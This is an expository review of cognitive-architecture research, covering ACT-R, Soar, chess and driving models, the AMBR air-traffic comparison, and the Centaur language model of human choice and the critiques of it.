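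It has five parts: perception, action, a working memory, a long-term memory for facts and a long-term memory for skills. The other four communicate through working memory. The mind runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds and chooses one deliberate act in each. It has no separate module for planning, so complicated behaviour has to come from many cycles in a row. Everything in long-term memory can be learned, and learning happens gradually as a by-product of doing things.

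Some of the agreement depends on what the three chose to compare. ACT-R selects one rule per cycle, and Soar selects one operator. The Common Model treats both as the choice of one act and leaves open how many rules fire in making that choice. This is reasonable if the number of rules is a detail, but that number was one of the main differences between the two theories. The Common Model also said little about emotion or about how people think about their own thinking.

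In 2021, Andrea Stocco of the University of Washington and his colleagues tested the model against brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow. The researchers matched each of the model's five parts to a brain region and worked out which regions should influence which. They compared the model's predictions with those of six other arrangements that neuroscientists had proposed. In three of these, information passes through a hierarchy of regions, and in the other three a central region connects to the rest. The Common Model fitted the data far better than any of them, on each task and overall.

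This is the widest test of an architecture against the brain so far, and the model could have failed it. But it tests only how the parts are arranged, not how they work. Blood flow changes over seconds, too slowly to reveal a 50-millisecond cycle, and the test could not distinguish ACT-R from Soar because they share the same arrangement. The team also included Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom. A model that beats six rivals might still lose to one that nobody thought of, so in 2022 Stocco and two colleagues inferred the connections from the scans without proposing candidates first. Their network shared many connections with the Common Model but also had some that the model lacks.

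### Did the programme split too?

Newell wanted psychology to have several competing unified theories, but he probably did not expect so many. In a 2020 survey, Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos estimated that several hundred cognitive architectures had been built. They examined 84, of which 49 were still under active development, and found more than 900 projects that used them. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, still cite about fifty architectures.

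Bennett and Gobet trace the growth in the number of architectures to Newell's argument. By 1990 he thought that psychology had about 10,000 established regularities and should stop adding to them until it had a theory to unify them. Many researchers agreed and each built one, but they started from different kinds of behaviour and levels of detail. Soar works with symbols, Grossberg's ART with networks, and ACT-R with both. Bennett and Gobet then present CogAct, a model that learns to classify literature, chess positions and music. It builds on another tradition, which goes back to Chase and Simon's work on chess. They argue, in part, that earlier models relied too much on hand-coded knowledge.

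So the programme divided, much as AI had. Soar and ACT-R have their own software, training and meetings, and someone who has spent years learning one has little reason to start on the other. Newell's game of "Anything you can do, I can do" relied on researchers continuing to test their theories on each other's tasks, but most groups choose their own. In 1992 Steven Vere proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which architectures would compete across a fixed set of events and a good all-rounder could win without being the best at any of them. The Newell Test was a step towards such a contest, but it set no common tasks and produced no running record of scores.

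The division between architectures is milder than the one between Newell's experimenters, because people who use the same architecture share mechanisms. Anyone who models driving or air-traffic control in ACT-R can use an improvement to its account of visual attention. The Common Model shows that some of the differences between architectures are smaller than their separate communities suggest. In 2025 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and colleagues proposed extending it to cover how people reason about their own thinking, with only small additions to working memory. New frameworks still keep appearing, including the 2026 proposal to treat Soar's control cycle as a special case of operations on a graph.

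The Common Model's supporters have agreed on a description that doesn't run as a program, so it cannot produce a response time for Sternberg's task or a list of recalled words. Anyone who wants those has to pick one of the architectures. In 1973 Newell judged a theory by whether it could do the task, so the Common Model alone would not pass his test.

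## Models of whole complex tasks

Newell's second remedy was to pick one complex task and build a theory of all of it, which psychologists could try without agreeing on an architecture. He suggested chess. Researchers have also modelled driving, a video game, air combat and air-traffic control, mostly in ACT-R or Soar.

### Chess

The chess work starts from experiments that Chase and Simon published in 1973. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from a real game, the master replaced about 16 pieces, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three replaced only a few, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

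The players put pieces down in bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces in the same burst often defended one another or stood side by side. Chase and Simon took each burst to be a *chunk*, here meaning a pattern of pieces that the player recognises as a unit. (Soar's chunks are rules and ACT-R's are facts.) They proposed that everyone can hold about the same number of chunks in mind, but that a master's chunks contain more pieces.

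Two results did not fit. The master recalled more chunks than the other players, as well as larger ones. And in 1976 Neil Charness gave players a different task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, which should have emptied their short-term memory, but they forgot very little.

Fernand Gobet and Simon dealt with both problems in a program called CHREST, a descendant of EPAM. Its knowledge is a branching network of tests. A pattern enters at the top and follows the branches whose tests it passes until no further test applies, and the model then retrieves the chunk stored at that point. Bennett and Gobet describe how such a network learns. If the stored chunk conflicts with what the model is looking at, the model adds a branch so that it can tell the two patterns apart. If the chunk is correct but incomplete, the model adds an item to it. In CHREST, some familiar chunks also grow into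 *templates*, which have empty slots that the model can fill in about a quarter of a second. A master can therefore store the details of a new position in long-term memory within a few seconds, and another task does not disturb them there.

In 2000 Gobet and Simon compared CHREST with players who had seen chess positions for between 1 and 60 seconds. They kept the learning times from EPAM's models of people memorising nonsense syllables instead of choosing new ones to suit chess. CHREST also predicted that strong players would remember even random positions slightly better than weak players, because someone who knows a great many patterns will find a few of them by chance. This contradicted a famous finding, but when Gobet and Simon reviewed the published experiments, they found the small advantage, which most of the individual studies had tested too few players to detect. One theory had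 connected results from different laboratories and from tasks as different as memorising syllables and remembering chess positions.

It explains much less about how people choose moves. In 1982 Holding and Reynolds showed players random positions, which strong and weak players remembered about equally well. The strong players still found better moves, so remembered patterns cannot explain all of their skill. Newell had wanted someone to attach a move to each familiar pattern and see how the program played. Gobet and Peter Jansen tried this in 1994 with a program called CHUMP, which chose its moves by recognition alone and played weakly. Gobet used another program to model how far ahead players look. The chess work therefore modelled memory, recognition and search in three separate programs, although all three are parts of one activity.

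Neural networks predict human chess moves better. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained one, Maia, on millions of online games. About half the time, it picks the move that a player of a given strength made. It does not show how the player found the move.

The patterns also seem too quick to learn. Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. CogAct, Bennett and Gobet's model in the same tradition, takes 10 seconds of simulated time to create a chunk. At that rate, creating 100,000 chunks would take less than 300 hours, plus some time to fill them in, but masters study for years. Either most of that study teaches something other than patterns, or people learn patterns much more slowly than the model does.

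Bennett and Gobet criticise CHREST for a different reason. An earlier CHREST model that sorted positions by opening relied on hand-written chess rules, one of which directed its attention to pieces under attack. Nobody had explained how players learn such rules, and the rules are useless for anything except chess. CogAct has no such rules. It processes novels, piano scores and chess positions as strings of symbols, and learns from all of them with the same mechanism. It correctly identified the author of 41 out of 60 unfamiliar texts (guessing among six authors would get 10) and the composer of 42 out of 60 pieces (guessing would get 15). For chess, it built about 3,000 chunks and then correctly classified about 85 percent of new positions as French or Sicilian openings.

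That is a good result for a model with no chess rules, but the chess part was easy because Black's first move determines which of the two openings it is, and the difference usually remains visible in the pawns. CogAct also learned each position one row of the board at a time, so it could not learn a castled king and the pawns protecting it on the next row as a single pattern. Chase and Simon found that this is one of the most common patterns. Bennett and Gobet did not compare CogAct's performance at chess with that of human players. Removing the special rules made the model more general, but it no longer explains most of what CHREST had explained about chess.

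### Driving

A driver's steering and eye movements can be recorded continuously, so a model of driving can be wrong in more ways than a model that names a chess opening. Dario Salvucci built a driving model in ACT-R and, in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (2006), compared it with 11 people in a driving simulator. The model drives an ordinary car on a multilane highway with moderate traffic. It steers, controls its speed, checks for other cars and decides when to overtake.

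To steer, the model looks at two points. The near point is in the middle of the lane, 10 metres from the car. The far point is the vanishing point of a straight road, the inside edge of an approaching bend, or the car in front. At each update the model changes the steering angle by

16 × (change in far angle) + 4 × (change in near angle) + 3 × (near angle) × (seconds since last update)

The angles are the directions in which the driver sees the two points, in radians. The first two terms keep the points steady in the driver's view, and the third brings the car back to the middle of the lane. A shift in the far point turns the wheel four times as much as an equal shift in the near point. A bend also shows up in the far point first, so the model starts to turn before it reaches the bend. To change lanes, it switches to the near and far points of the other lane.

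ACT-R limits how often the model can update its steering. Each update takes three rules at 50 milliseconds each, so updates are at least 150 milliseconds apart. At the human drivers' average speed of about 106 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 4 metres in that time. The model can't steer while it is checking a mirror, because only one rule fires at a time. It stores the cars it has seen as items in declarative memory, which fade. Salvucci pointed out that the model could therefore forget a car in its blind spot and pull out in front of it, though he had not yet tested whether people make this mistake for the same reason.

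He compared 311 minutes of human driving with 50 minutes of driving by the model. The figures below are R², the proportion of the variation in the human averages that the model's averages account for.

| Measure | Keeping in lane, including bends | Changing lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Position in the lane | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Where the driver looked | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Salvucci set eight of the model's twelve driving parameters informally. He adjusted the other four, including the three weights in the steering rule, while checking how well the model fitted these same measures, so the high figures for steering are weaker evidence than they look. Two findings that he had not designed into the model are more persuasive. Like people, the model drifts slightly towards the inside of a bend, because it steers to keep the inside edge of the road steady in its view. It also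 rarely looks directly at the near point, as people rarely do, because it needs only the direction of that point, which it can get from peripheral vision.

The worst fit is in the glances during a lane change. People gradually move their eyes to the new lane, starting at or before the start of the manoeuvre, while the model switches almost completely. The model also takes about 6.4 seconds to change lanes, against 5.1 for people. The human curves are averages over 11 drivers, which Newell had warned against, though an earlier study by Salvucci and Rob Gray found that the steering rule could match individual drivers if they rescaled its weights.

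The model leaves out city streets, learning to drive, and differences in strategy between drivers. But an earlier version did something Newell had hoped for when Salvucci combined it with models of people dialling a mobile phone. Dialling and steering compete for the same processor, which applies one rule at a time, so the combined model predicted how much dialling would disturb the steering. Researchers are still extending ACT-R models of driving. *CogDriver* matches people's number of course corrections, average speed and rate of learning, and its developers use it to look for human behaviour that ACT-R still lacks.

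### Space Fortress

In 2017 the psychologist Wayne Gray argued that action games are the kind of task Newell had asked for in 1973. A game records everything the player does. Players range from beginners to people with thousands of hours of practice, whereas most experiments study people who are new to the task. Gray thought psychologists could use games to study both how players differ and how each one improves.

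Psychologists at the University of Illinois had built a game for this purpose in the 1980s. In *Space Fortress* the player steers a ship without brakes around a fortress, dodges its shells and fires at it. Ten well-spaced hits make the fortress vulnerable, and the player must then switch to a quick double shot to destroy it. Mines also appear, each marked with a letter, and the player has to remember which letters belong to enemies. This is Sternberg's memory task, but the player does it while also trying not to crash, so a theory of memory scanning that holds only when people do the task by itself would fail here.

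Anderson's group has worked on the game in ACT-R for years. In 2019 Anderson and four colleagues published a model that learns two simplified versions of it. The model starts with the instructions stored as facts that it must look up and interpret, and practice turns them into rules it can apply directly. A player must also learn quantities such as how long to hold a key or how far ahead of a turning target to aim. ACT-R's existing modules could not learn these, so the researchers added one that tries out settings and keeps those that work. The model's improvement closely followed people's.

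The new module counts both for and against the approach. Experiments that last half a second had never exposed the gap, which is a good reason to study larger tasks. But if each new task leads to a new module, the architecture gains free parameters along with its successes, and only later tasks can show whether the module describes a real part of cognition or was just added to fit one task. Psychologists also built *Space Fortress* partly from tasks they already understood. The game tests whether their theories can work together, but it may reveal less about activities that weren't designed for research.

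### TacAir-Soar and competent behaviour

TacAir-Soar is the largest model of any of these tasks. Laird, Randolph Jones and their colleagues wrote it in the 1990s to fly simulated aircraft in American military exercises. It contained more than 5,000 rules, based on what pilots and other experts told its programmers. It could fly most kinds of mission that American fixed-wing aircraft flew, take new orders in the air, and coordinate with people and with other simulated pilots. In October 1997, in the Synthetic Theater of War exercise, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours, on more than 700 scheduled flights.

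This is a genuine slab of behaviour, and it showed that Soar could keep thousands of rules working together in real time. An architecture that could not do this would be a poor theory of the mind. But the designers wanted simulated pilots that participants in the exercise would find believable, so they judged the program mainly by whether it flew its missions properly. They did not check its decisions against the reaction times and mistakes of individual human pilots.

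Competent behaviour is weak evidence about how the mind works because many different processes can produce it. A person and a pocket calculator both find that 538 + 247 = 785, but only the person takes longer over it than over 531 + 248, because it involves carrying. A child who forgets to carry may answer 775. If a program sometimes gives 775 too, it probably adds column by column, which nobody could have inferred from the answer 785. Response times and mistakes can therefore separate theories that agree on every correct answer, as with the three toy programs for Sternberg's task. Similarly, Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, so its victory is almost no evidence about how the champion thought.

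A model's mistakes are good evidence for a theory only if they follow from that theory. A programmer could give TacAir-Soar a random delay and a small chance of choosing the wrong weapon, and its average performance might then look human. Salvucci's model, however, drifts on bends because of the way it steers, not because anyone programmed the drift.

### Four architectures and one air-traffic task

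The builders of each of these models had chosen its task. In 2000 the US Air Force Research Laboratory began a fairer comparison called AMBR, for Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation. Gluck and Pew's *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (2005) is the organisers' record of it. An independent company, BBN Technologies, designed the tasks and collected the human data, and four teams modelled the same scenarios. According to *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001), the teams used ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar, which combined Soar with EPIC's perceptual and motor components.

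The first comparison was about doing several things at once. The person or model controlled the middle sector of a simplified airspace, accepting planes from neighbouring controllers, greeting them, passing them on and answering requests to speed up. Most jobs needed two messages with a wait in between, so other jobs kept arriving before the last one was finished. In one version of the display, the controller had to read lists of messages to find out what needed doing. In the other, planes changed colour according to the action they needed. The controller had 10, 7.5 or 5 minutes to complete the same number of actions, and received penalty points for every delay or omission.

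In *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications*, Lebiere describes the ACT-R entry, which had only 36 rules. He wrote what he considered the most natural model for ACT-R, without studying how the human controllers went about the task, and left the architecture's parameters at values earlier models had used. He roughly estimated only two numbers from the data, 1 second for a mouse action and half a second for a glance. Random noise in memory and in the choice of rules made each run different, and he treated each run as another participant.

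The organisers gave the teams human results from one set of scenarios and withheld the results from another until the models had run on it. Marshall and Bartels (2005), in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*, report that the 16 people made more mistakes, took longer and reported more effort when they had to read the messages, and that the gap in performance and speed widened as the pace increased. All four models showed the same pattern, though some matched the human results more closely than others on particular measures.

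This is disappointing as evidence for any one architecture. Gluck and Young report that the teams handled multitasking in different ways, and the data did not rule out any of them. The four theories had produced much the same averages, like Townsend's serial and parallel models. The withheld scenarios were a weaker test than they sound, because they rearranged the kinds of demand the teams had already seen.

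A panel of experts who reviewed the results had other objections. The effort ratings came from a questionnaire people filled in after each scenario, and people may not judge their own workload well. Nobody had recorded where the controllers looked, so their strategies were unknown. Marshall and Bartels repeated the experiment with 16 new people and an eye tracker, and found that the way people looked at the screen depended on the display and the pace. Newell's first rule in 1973 was to know the method your subject is using, but four teams in AMBR had matched the subjects' scores without knowing their methods.

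The second comparison added a learning problem and a harder test. Gluck and Pew, in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, a conference abstract, explain that controllers now also had to accept or refuse pilots' requests to change altitude, and had to learn from feedback which answer was right. It depended on the plane's fuel, its size and the turbulence. Each of these had two values, giving eight kinds of plane, and the organisers used three ways of dividing them:

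| Structure | What decides the right answer | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | One property alone | Find the property |
| Type III | One property, with exceptions | Find the property and remember the exceptions |
| Type VI | All three together, with no simple rule | Memorise all eight kinds |

In Type VI, changing any one property reverses the answer, so a person who knows only two of them has to guess. The psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied these structures in 1961 with people who had no other task. In AMBR, people handled 16 altitude requests in each ten-minute scenario, along with 0, 12 or 16 transfers of planes to other controllers. There were nine conditions, with ten people in each.

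The teams had the learning data while building their models, and the organisers expected the models to fit it fairly well. So the organisers added a transfer test, which people took after learning, and did not give the teams the human answers in advance. This is the right sort of test by Roberts and Pashler's standard, because a model adjusted to follow a learning curve may have learned something quite different from what people learned, and new questions can reveal the difference.

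For the second comparison, the EPIC-Soar team kept their air-traffic model and added SCA, an existing Soar model of concept learning. Soar researchers had developed SCA on its own, and it now had to work within a job with constant interruptions. The shuttle model had similarly combined separate theories of language and attention.

### Shared machinery, separate knowledge

Models of driving show most clearly how new islands of research can form. J. Aasman modelled drivers in Soar in 1995, and Tsimhoni and Liu later did so in a third architecture, QN-MHP. Salvucci notes that the Soar model concentrated on approaching intersections and the QN-MHP model on keeping in lane, while his own drove on highways. Nobody can combine the three models into a driver who leaves the highway and turns left at the lights, because each depends on a different architecture. Newell had expected a single complex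 task to force researchers to connect their studies. It does so within one laboratory or among people who use the same software, but another group can model the same task and ignore the first group's work.

The record is better within a single architecture. Salvucci's driver model and Lebiere's air traffic controller model both use rules that take 50 milliseconds each, along with the same memory equations, and Salvucci and Lebiere left nearly all of these settings unchanged. But the two models do not share knowledge. None of the driving rules help with air traffic, and both sets of rules were written by hand.

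In *A Multitasking General Executive for Compound Continuous Tasks*, Salvucci observes that models of real-world multitasking usually contain a "customized executive", a set of rules for switching between jobs that does not easily carry over to other domains. His own model of highway driving had one. He proposed a general scheduler for ACT-R to interleave separately written models. Marshall and Bartels report that he tried it on driving alone, while tuning a radio and while dialling a phone, and that the combined model's glances matched people's very well. Every later model that uses the scheduler needs one less piece of hand-written knowledge, which is the kind of accumulation Newell wanted, though all the tests involved driving.

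It is harder to avoid writing the task rules by hand. In *Production Compilation*, Taatgen and Lee modelled how people learn another simulated air-traffic task. Their ACT-R model starts with general procedures and, with practice, combines them into rules specific to the task, so Taatgen and Lee could compare its progress with people's at levels from the whole task down to single keystrokes. They did not have to write the expert's rules, but they did have to write the general procedures, which stand in for what a person already knows before starting the task, such as how to follow an instruction and search a list.

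## Pooled experiments and a single model trained on them

In the 2020s some researchers started with data instead of hand-written knowledge. They collected the results of many experiments in a common format and looked for a single model that would account for all of them.

### Sampling the space of possible experiments

Abdullah Almaatouq of MIT and five colleagues borrowed Newell's image for the title of a 2022 article, "Beyond playing 20 questions with nature". They argued that theories about behaviour are usually too vague for a reader to know when two experiments should agree. For example, one laboratory might find that groups solve puzzles better than their best member, using groups of three who talk for ten minutes. Another might find the opposite with groups of eight who exchange messages for an hour. The results may contradict each other, or they may differ because of the size of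 the group or the use of messages instead of talk. Repeating either study more carefully would not show which explanation is right.

Under a proposal called *integrative experiment design*, researchers first list the ways in which experiments on their question can differ, such as group size, time limit and kind of puzzle. Every possible experiment is then one combination of settings, and ten features with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Researchers run a sample of these and judge theories by how well they predict the results of combinations nobody has run yet. Because the same features describe every experiment, researchers know how each result relates to the others.

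*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. Moshe Hoffman and two colleagues welcomed the designs but thought the lack of well-specified theories was an equally serious problem that better designs would not solve. Marina Dubova and colleagues worried that researchers would commit themselves to one set of features while still finding out which experiments were worth running. Almaatouq's group replied that the commentaries had increased their confidence in the approach. Dubova's worry is hard to dismiss, though, because researchers have to choose the features, and they can't deliberately vary one that nobody has thought of. The list also covers only what the experimenter controls. That doesn't include the method each person uses, so two people in the same experiment may still be doing different things.

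### Nearly 10,000 gambles

Joshua Peterson and four colleagues, including Tom Griffiths, who was also on Almaatouq's team, had already published a study along these lines in *Science* in 2021. They studied risky choice, in which a person picks one of two gambles, such as £3 for certain or an 80 percent chance of £4. The second is worth £3.20 on average, but many people take the £3. Expected utility theory explains this with a curve relating money to satisfaction, on which the fourth pound adds less than the third. Prospect theory, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, adds a second curve for probabilities, because people treat an 80 percent chance as if it were smaller.

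Earlier experiments had used far fewer problems, and researchers often picked them to expose a weakness in a rival theory. Peterson's team generated nearly 10,000 problems. They trained neural networks on people's choices but constrained each network to the form of a particular theory, so that it could learn only the shape of that theory's curves. They could relax one assumption at a time and measure how much the predictions improved. The curves looked much like those that theorists had drawn by hand. The most accurate theory that a person could interpret had two curves for value and two for probability, and mixed them in proportions that depended on the problem. It predicted people's choices almost as well as a network with no theory built in.

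The study found that which theory is right depends on the problem, and it measured how. It did not explain how a person recognises what kind of problem they are facing. The team also predicted the proportion of people who would choose each gamble. If 60 percent take the £3, everybody may be wavering, or two groups may be following different rules, and the average would be the same either way.

### Natural tasks and shared benchmarks

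An experimenter can sample many gambles, but they are all still gambles on a screen. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* that theories built on such tasks may not hold outside them. In one study, 10 percent of people who read about a runaway trolley said they would push a man off a bridge to save five others, but 65 percent pushed him in virtual reality. In another, people who had searched for objects in a virtual home remembered them better than people who had tried to memorise them.

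They want the same model to predict behaviour in the simple version of a task and in increasingly natural ones. They also propose that researchers pool their experiments in growing collections, which they call dynamic meta-benchmarks, with a standard way to run any model on all of them. A researcher who thinks a theory is wrong would add an experiment that it fails, and the next theory would have to explain that experiment and all the earlier ones. Something like this has happened with Brain-Score, a benchmark for models of how people and monkeys recognise objects. Critics pointed to experiments on which the leading neural networks behaved unlike people, and the benchmark's developers added many of them to the collection.

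Their best example is a dispute about the medial temporal lobe, a brain region known mainly for its role in memory. Some researchers found that people need it to spot the odd one out among "complex" pictures, and others found no such effect. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the original pictures from both sides through a neural network trained on images. People needed the region only for pictures where the network could not find the odd one out. Researchers had used "complex" for some pictures the network could solve and some it could not, so the label obscured the difference, much as Newell had feared.

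Carvalho and Lampinen ask for models that start from a theory. They explicitly set aside black-box models trained to reproduce experimental data, such as Centaur, though they think these may help to design experiments.

### Turning experiments into text

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz at the research centre Helmholtz Munich developed Centaur with about forty others, including Griffiths and Peterson. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Centaur* as "a foundation model of human cognition", meaning a general model that others can adapt to many uses. The version in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), opens with Newell's case for unified theories.

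The team first built a dataset called Psych-101, which holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making. They wrote out each person's whole session in ordinary English. In one experiment, the transcript begins with the task instructions: the person will plant trees in two gardens and must learn which trees grow best in each. It then has a line for every round. In one round, a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 comes up for the North garden. The person rejects it by pressing J, gets no points, and learns that planting it would have earned 50. Special brackets mark each key the person pressed.

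Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments by hand and kept only those with public data on every choice. They left out any experiment that would lose much when written as text, which excludes many that depend on pictures or sounds. They acknowledge this bias and say that the participants are mostly from rich Western countries.

### Training on the choices

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text. Training such a model further on a narrower set of examples is called fine-tuning. The team left the original parameters unchanged. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by large matrices. The team added to each matrix the product of two thin matrices, each eight numbers wide, and trained only the thin matrices. For an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, which holds 64 million numbers, the two thin ones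 hold 128,000 in total. The additions came to 0.15 percent of Llama's parameters, about 105 million numbers.

During training, the model predicted each next word or piece of a word in the transcripts, but only its errors on the marked key presses counted, so it had to learn what people chose rather than how experimenters phrase their instructions. The team went through the data once, which took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training led to *overfitting*, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere.

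### New people and new experiments

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent. For each test choice, the model took the session so far as input and assigned a probability to each possible response. Its score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's response, so a lower score is better. Guessing between two equally likely keys scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's response a probability of about 64 percent, and 0.56 to about 57 percent.

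| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options (training had two, or more than three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised models are 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, such as prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one. Binz and colleagues wrote that it had won the equivalent of 16 of Vere's decathlons.

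The second row of the table uses the two-step task. A player chooses one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 percent of the time. On the planet, the player chooses an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A simple learner chooses the same ship again because it led to treasure. A learner with a mental map of the game switches to the other ship, which usually goes to that planet. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version and tested on one with magic carpets.

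The comparison with specialised models somewhat favoured Centaur. Researchers usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everybody. In the three-option experiment, the competing model took its parameters from a two-option task and scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing. Orr and colleagues also point out that none of the 14 models came from an architecture such as ACT-R or Soar. The improvement over Llama is more secure, because both models had the same information and differed only in the fine-tuning.

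Centaur also helped to predict response times, though the model itself does not take longer over some decisions than others. People tend to be slower when they are less certain, so the researchers measured how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the options and fitted a statistical formula relating this to nearly four million human response times. The formula accounted for 87 percent of the variation with Centaur, 77 percent with the specialised models and 75 percent with Llama. In ACT-R the predicted time comes from the steps the model goes through, but here the formula supplied it afterwards.

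### A formula found with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues included one case study to show how an uninterpretable model might lead to a theory that people can understand. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. The team gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked it to explain the choices. One suggestion was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

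The team turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur on AIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra free parameters. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better, so the formula missed something predictable in the choices. The team then looked at the ten choices where Centaur most outperformed the formula. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies.

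Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the second and third like B. Counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. Following the experts' reliability, with each expert worth half as much as the one before, gives A 1 and B 0.75. If a person puts a weight σ on reliability and the rest on counting, B's total is 2 − 1.25σ and A's stays at 1, so the person prefers A when σ is above 0.8. The new formula is a single rule that anybody can read, and it scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. The original researchers had concluded that people weigh all the ratings by reliability, but this analysis suggests that people mix two shortcuts.

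### Predicting choices without the task

Several groups have since asked where Centaur's advantage comes from. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that much of it comes from people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. If somebody repeats the last key 80 percent of the time, a program that uses only this pattern scores 0.50. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when they gave it no task at all. When they removed the history of choices, it did worse than those models on other tasks.

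Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a related test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

| What Centaur received | Beat the specialised models in | Beat Llama in |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 |
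| An order to always answer J | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 | |

They concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it also uses other information in the text.

The three tests are not equally informative. A reader who saw only the rounds of the garden experiment could work out the task from them, so doing well without instructions proves little. The test with the instruction to answer J is also ambiguous. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant does next, and if the transcript shows a participant pressing other keys for fifty rounds, it makes sense to predict that they will carry on. The list of bare keys gives the strongest result, because it contains nothing about trees or gardens. It shows that the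 specialised models leave out regularities in the order of choices that are strong enough to outweigh everything those models include about the task. These regularities are real human behaviour, but they are not what the experimenters were studying.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought four tasks could not refute the broader programme but that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Ding said their work was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

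### Letting the model play by itself

In these tests Centaur always received the person's actual behaviour up to that point. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked what happens when it acts as the participant and continues from its own earlier choices. They illustrate the difference with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after fifty rounds they swap. A program that just repeats the last choice predicts a human player well, since people rarely switch. When the program plays on its own, it never switches machines, even after the swap.

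Centaur predicted the choices in this game, which came from a simulated learner rather than from people, better than Llama did. When each model played by itself, Centaur adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all, while Llama came closer to the simulated learner. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes, a specialised model beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at producing humanlike ones. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

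Results on the horizon task appeared to conflict with the original paper. In this task, people choose between two slot machines either once or six times, and with six choices ahead they use some early ones to explore. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues plotted how often it chose the better machine at each stage of a game. People's choices improve as a game goes on and depend on its length, but Centaur's didn't properly show either pattern. Both reports can be right, because a model can earn the same total through different choices. The total is therefore a poor test, as it was for the four models of air-traffic control.

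### Outside the human range

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested Centaur beyond what any participant could do. They argue that it has none of the basic limits of a human mind, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports critics' complaints that Centaur recalls far too many digits and responds at superhuman speed.

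An ACT-R model could not easily do either, because the limits on its memory and speed are part of the theory and apply even in situations that nobody has tested. Centaur has limits only where its training data showed them. Few experimenters give people 200 digits to remember, so Centaur had little data from which to learn that people fail at this.

Bowers and colleagues also think Binz's team never put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests built around the effects that distinguish one theory from another. Even if Centaur did behave like a person under every manipulation, they doubt psychologists would have learned anything about why. They agree that Psych-101 itself is valuable.

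### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour *sans* cognition. Newell wanted to unify mechanisms, and Centaur proposes none. As they put it, Centaur performs only one task, estimating the next piece of text, and the transcribers turned 160 different experiments into that task. Orr's co-authors include Christian Lebiere, Andrea Stocco and Frank Ritter, who have spent years working on the cognitive architecture ACT-R, so they have a stake in the debate.

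They also compare the number of parameters in the model with the number of choices in the data. Llama has 70 billion parameters, about 7,000 for every choice in Psych-101. That ratio overstates the problem, because the team adjusted only about 105 million of them, or roughly ten for each choice. This is still far more than the two parameters in Sternberg's line, but tests on new people and new experiments guard against the simplest kind of overfitting.

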